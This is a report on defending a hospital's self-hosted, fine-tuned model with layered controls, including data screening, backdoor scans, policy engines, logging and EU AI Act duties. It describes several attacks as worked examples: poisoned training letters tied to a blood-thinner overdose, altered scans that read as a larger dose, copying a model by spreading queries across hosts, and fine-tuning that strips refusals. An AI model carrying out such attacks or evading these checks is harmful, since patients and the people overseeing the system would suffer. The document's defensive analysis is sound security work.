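No single control stops every attack, so an organisation that runs a model needs several, some of which other companies will operate. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model that reads text and images, fine-tunes it on 200,000 discharge letters and runs it on its own servers. Staff log in and send requests through an API. The model summarises records, reads scanned letters from other clinics and proposes prescriptions. The hospital builds a policy engine around the model, a program that applies fixed rules to each request and each proposed action. The rules determine whose records a member of staff may open, and the engine holds every prescription until a doctor approves it.

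### Who can see what

The hospital is the deployer, the host because it runs the API, and a developer because it fine-tuned the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) define a model provider as an organisation that develops, trains and distributes foundational or fine-tuned models. The hospital fits this definition except that it does not distribute the model.

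The hospital has every parameter of the base model but cannot recover the training data from them, apart from a few memorised passages. Developers rarely publish the data, and even published data would be hard to check. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 190 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need almost 1,500 years to finish them. Software can search the text much faster, but only for things that someone has thought to look for.

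A running model also receives no information about what other accounts are doing. Each time it runs, it receives one request and whatever the host attaches, such as earlier messages from the same conversation. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so one account's request doesn't affect how the model processes the next account's. A busy host also runs many copies of a model and sends each request to whichever copy is free. Only the host's logs contain all the requests. Here the hospital keeps those logs, so it can compare all its staff accounts. Nobody can compare all the accounts that use the base model, because everyone who downloaded it keeps separate logs or none.

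### The controls side by side

In the table, "reduces" means a control makes the attack harder or less likely to succeed, and "no effect" means it gives no useful protection. Each rating applies only under the condition beside it.

| Control | Who can apply it | Poisoning and backdoors | Adversarial inputs | Model extraction | Recovery of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes and source records | Dataset host, developer; deployer for its own data | Prevents use of files altered after signing, if someone checks them | No effect | No effect | No effect |
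| Data screening | Dataset host, developer; deployer for its own data | Reduces, if the poison looks unusual | No effect | No effect | Reduces, if it removes private details and repeats |
| Backdoor tests | Developer; deployer with the parameters | Detects, if the test covers that kind of backdoor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Adversarial training | Developer; deployer that can retrain | Reduces, if the trigger is a slight alteration | Reduces, if training covered that kind of change | No effect | No effect |
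| Differential privacy | Developer or deployer, whichever trains on the private data | Reduces, if poisoned records are few and ε is small | No effect | No effect | Reduces, if ε is small for each person |
| Account checks and rate limits | Cloud or API provider; deployer with its own API | Reduces, if the model learns from users' requests | Reduces, if the attacker must search by querying | Reduces, if the host links accounts | Reduces, if the attack takes many attempts |
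| Usage monitoring | Cloud or API provider; deployer with its own API | Detects, once the backdoor causes visible misbehaviour | Detects, if the attacker sends many similar inputs | Detects, if the requests differ from honest use | Detects, if the attacker repeats the attempt |
| Withholding scores and reasoning | Cloud or API provider; deployer with its own API | No effect | Reduces, if the attacker has no similar model | Reduces, if the copier needs the hidden part | Reduces, if the attack uses scores |
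| Action checks | Deployer | Prevents the damage, if it takes a forbidden action | Prevents the damage, if it takes a forbidden action | No effect | No effect |
| Output filters | Cloud or API provider; deployer | Detects, if a trusted source contradicts the answer | Detects, if a trusted source contradicts the answer | Reduces, if it blocks leaked reasoning | Prevents exact copies of text on its list |

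The mark for adversarial training against backdoors is based on OWASP's *Development-time threats*, which suggests that such training can weaken triggers made of slight alterations. The training would do little against a trigger such as a company's name.

The hospital can apply most of these controls to its own letters, accounts and servers, but not the ones that had to be applied before it downloaded the model.

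### Following each attack through the hospital

An attacker could have put a backdoor in the base model long before the hospital chose it. The developer had the earliest chance to stop this, by screening the pretraining data and guarding the parameters. As OWASP points out, whoever obtains a finished model cannot prevent tampering that happens before they receive it. The hospital's first chance comes when it chooses a supplier. It should ask the developer for a signed list of files, a description of the data sources, the results of any backdoor tests and a promise to report any problems it discovers later. The signature needs to cover every file the model needs, because changes to files other than the parameters, such as the one that splits text into tokens, can also alter the model's behaviour.

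The hospital should scan the model when it arrives and again after fine-tuning. The command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked much more often after clean fine-tuning, so a scan of the raw model alone could miss a similar backdoor. The hospital should keep the hashes of both versions and the scan results.

The hospital has much more control over the discharge letters. Suppose a contractor types them up from dictation, and someone at the contractor adds a line to 100 letters that links an odd phrase to a double dose of a blood thinner. The hospital's earliest control is at intake, where it can copy the letters into a separate area that the contractor can't access, screen them, record their hashes and train only on that copy. If it screens the letters but leaves them where the contractor can still edit them, the attacker can add the line after the screening. To trace a bad letter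 later, the hospital needs its access logs, a list of the letters behind each version of the model, and the contractor's record of who typed what.

OWASP also lists adding clean data as a way to outnumber a small amount of poison. The hospital shouldn't count on that, because it made little difference to the fine-tuning backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

As an example of an adversarial input, suppose a patient who wants more of a strong painkiller alters a scanned letter from another clinic so that the model reads 40 mg where a person reads 10 mg. Rate limits don't help, because anyone can download the base model and compute the alteration at home. If the hospital fine-tuned the model only on text, the part that processes images may be identical to the public version, and the downloaded copy would be an almost perfect substitute for the hospital's model.

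The earliest control here is adversarial training by the base developer. The hospital can ask which perturbations the developer trained and tested against, but it would do better to stop relying on the scan. The policy engine can compare the proposed dose with the other clinic's electronic prescription and hold the order if they differ. The doctor's approval is a better check if the screen shows the original scan next to the dose. The hospital should also keep the original image file, since compressing it could erase the perturbation an investigator would need to find.

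The base model is free, but a rival might use the hospital's API to copy what fine-tuning added, such as the ability to write good discharge letters. The first control is the login, which limits access to staff, so the rival would need an insider or a stolen password. Large-scale copying is also fairly easy to notice because it differs from normal use. If a busy doctor sends 60 requests in a shift, collecting 20,000 answers at that pace would take about 333 shifts, so collecting them in a week would stand out at once.

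Stealing the file that holds the fine-tuned parameters would be quicker. *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, lists self-hosted and open-weight deployments without strong isolation among the common points of failure. The hospital therefore needs to log access to the file as well as requests to the model. If it rents its servers, it has to get some of those records from the cloud provider, and the contract should specify how long the provider keeps them.

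The policy engine stops a nurse from opening the record of a patient on another ward, but it cannot apply that rule to sentences the model memorised from the same patient's discharge letter, because all staff use the same model parameters. To make training data harder to recover, the hospital can first leave out letters and details that the model doesn't need, such as names and addresses. It can then fine-tune with differential privacy, treating all of one patient's letters as a single record. Finally, it can filter the model's outputs, which should work better here than on a public chatbot because the hospital has a list of its patients' names.

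The evidence to keep for this attack is ε, δ, the protected unit, the version of the training code and the results of any audit. If an outside company does the fine-tuning, the letters have to leave the hospital, so the contract must specify who may read them, when the company will delete them and whether it may train other models on them.

These records are of little use if an intruder can rewrite them. OWASP recommends a signed log entry that links the input, the output and the model version, with a time stamp from an independent service. The entry needs the output as well as the input because a language model can give different answers to the same request. During an investigation, the hospital should also suspend routine deletion of its logs.

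### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the hospital puts three checks between an attack and a patient: a guard model that reads each request, a second model that reviews each answer, and the policy engine. Each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three. Those attacks always get through, so the combined miss rate is at least 5%, or 50 times the first figure. If c is the share of attacks that defeats every layer together and q is each layer's miss rate on the rest, then:

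miss rate = c + (1 − c) × q³

If three layers share a weakness that lets 5% of attacks past all of them, and each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, then each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. If those other misses are independent, the three layers together miss 5.01% of attacks, almost all because of the shared weakness. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the combined miss rate above 5%. A fourth layer that misses 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 0.5%.

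The guard model and the assistant are most clearly at risk of failing together if the hospital fine-tunes both from the same poisoned base model, because one trigger could then work on both. Buying the guard from another developer helps, but both developers may have trained on the same web crawl, including the same planted documents. The two models may also share a published image encoder.

Even fixed rules can fail along with the models. Suppose the policy engine checks each dose against the patient's weight, but takes the weight from the assistant's summary. If an altered scan changed both the dose and the weight, the wrong dose would pass the check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls this kind of spread a "cross-layer cascade". Taking the weight from the hospital's own measurements would break the link between the models and the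 rules, as would barring any one administrator account from changing the model, the guard and the rules.

The hospital cannot find these dependencies by testing each layer alone. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks could together miss anything from 0 to 10%, depending on how much their failures overlap. If the layers failed independently, about one attack in 1,000 would get through all three. To measure the overlap, testers need to send the same attacks to every layer and record each decision, even when an earlier layer has blocked the attack. If none of 1,000 test attacks got through, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers could succeed more often, because they will look for whatever the testers left out.

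RAND attributes most real-world failures to the code that connects a model to other software, not to the model. That is a good reason to test the policy engine as rigorously as the models, and to ask what a manipulated assistant could do if the engine failed.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names most of these attacks. It covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

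The article sets no maximum ε, no minimum robust accuracy and no limit on requests. It also doesn't name model extraction. "Confidentiality attacks" most naturally means the recovery of private data, though it could include copying a secret model.

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

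Whether the hospital's assistant is high-risk depends on what it does. A tool that only drafts letters may not be high-risk, but one that proposes doses could well count as a medical device. Article 15 would then apply from August 2028 if device law also requires an outside assessment. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, so replacing the base model in 2029 would probably end the exemption. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

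Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied a similar problem with staff from an Italian bank. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model is responsible for the finished system, but the model's developer holds much of the evidence the company needs. They expect gaps in that evidence to make compliance harder to prove and to leave the people who use the system less able to oversee it.

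The amended Act partly deals with this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so an open licence alone would not exempt the developer of the hospital's base model. Breaking this duty can lead to a fine. The duty starts on the same dates as Article 15, and until then the hospital has only its bargaining power. A developer that offers its model as a free download may have no contract with the hospital beyond a standard licence.

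If the hospital bought a complete AI system and turned it into a high-risk one, the seller would normally have to share its documentation. The seller can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting that change, so the hospital should look for such a clause before it buys.

Two other sets of duties are already in force. EU data protection law covers the patients' letters regardless of the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act sets cybersecurity duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis, interprets both Article 15 and Article 55 as requiring resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but a model small enough to run on a hospital's own servers will often fall below that threshold.

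### What is only advice

Guidance from NIST, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance is more detailed than the law, but the hospital is not legally required to follow it. NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives organisations a common vocabulary, and its guidelines on differential privacy help them question a supplier's claim to provide it.

OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 4 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs). The list also includes supply chain risks and data and model poisoning. The ranking is a poor guide to how a hospital should divide its budget. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that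 practitioners put prompt injection first despite relatively few recorded cases. Incident records would also miss any backdoor that nobody has noticed.

The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines cover 18 areas of control. They call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. They also call for records that link each model version to its training data and the systems that use it. A hospital that retrains its model every three months would need those records to know which version an assessor had examined.

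The hospital could make this advice binding by requiring signed files, annual assessments and prompt notice of incidents in the purchase contract. A large hospital group has a fair chance of getting these terms, but a small clinic may have to accept the supplier's.

### Power, surveillance and cost

Platform controls give a lot of power to the companies that run them. Ansari describes a proposal for computing providers to serve as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers of AI rules. A single company could then record a customer's conduct, judge it and cut the customer off, while selling a competing product. The safeguards usually proposed are outside audits, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. These would help, but a company has little reason to offer a meaningful appeal unless a law or a powerful customer requires one. The hospital avoids much of the problem by running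 the model itself.

A hospital still has to monitor its own staff. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. In a hospital, the request log also duplicates many medical records. The hospital could keep the time, account, model version and a hash of the text for years, but delete the text itself after a few weeks. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that the model received a particular document, but not to search for similar requests, so the hospital would lose some ability to detect slow attacks.

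For small developers, the problem is that many of the costs don't shrink with the size of the company. The European Union now lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but still expects the same level of protection.

It works better for small developers if someone upstream does the work once. If a dataset host publishes signed hashes, every developer who uses the data can check them with almost no effort. If a large developer releases a robust image encoder, hundreds of small ones can build on it. But they would all share any weakness it has, so attackers have more reason to target a widely used component.

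### Sharing between providers

Hosts can detect more copying if they share usage data. Suppose each of four hosts investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 50,000 near-identical prompts in a month. A copier who sends 40,000 to each host stays below every threshold while collecting 160,000 answers. If the hosts combine their counts, the total is more than three times the threshold. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this kind of comparison.

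The hosts could share how often a suspicious prompt template appears, along with hashed payment details and network addresses, without exchanging their customers' prompts. Ordinary hashes of this data would be as easy to reverse as hashes of phone numbers. Hashes made with a secret key are safer if a trusted party holds the key.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If each host wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers and all four act on any host's flag, an honest customer who uses all of them has about a 0.4% chance of losing access everywhere. Requiring flags from two hosts would cut that to about six in a million if their errors were independent. But hosts will often make the same errors, because a customer with unusual but honest habits looks suspicious to all of them. Hosts should therefore share the evidence behind a flag and let each recipient judge it, even though this is slower than sharing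 a list of banned names.

For poisoning, the most useful thing to share is a warning. If a dataset host finds planted records, it can tell everyone who downloaded that version, and they can check their bills of materials. OWASP notes that vulnerability reporting is less mature among model providers than it is for ordinary software, so the hospital should check for advisories itself rather than rely on being warned.

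### After the weights are downloaded

The most serious objection is that a developer loses its platform controls when it publishes a model's parameters. It can no longer limit requests, ban accounts or read logs. An honest user such as the hospital can apply these controls itself, because it runs its own accounts and logs. Having the parameters also lets the hospital scan them, test its copy with gradient-based attacks and keep a fixed version, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it without notice.

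When an attacker downloads a model, no one else is there to run the controls. A developer can prevent this for a strong model by not releasing it for download. But Ansari cites arguments that capable, efficient open-weight models have already made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, and that restricting such models without also governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere. Ansari also rates no mechanism, including hosting, as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

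Some protections are copied along with the model's parameters. A record that the developer removed from the training data before training stays out of every copy. A differential privacy guarantee continues to hold for the original training data, even after someone fine-tunes or distils the model. The robustness gained from adversarial training is copied too, although further training can weaken it. Refusals are the least dependable, because fine-tuning can remove them. A signed hash lets an honest user recognise an altered copy but doesn't stop anyone from making one.

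The hospital would face the same choice if it published its fine-tuned model for other hospitals. Its logins, rate limits and policy engine would not apply to the published copies. The letters used in training would still be protected if the hospital had trained the model with a strong privacy guarantee for each patient, but not if it had relied on an output filter instead.
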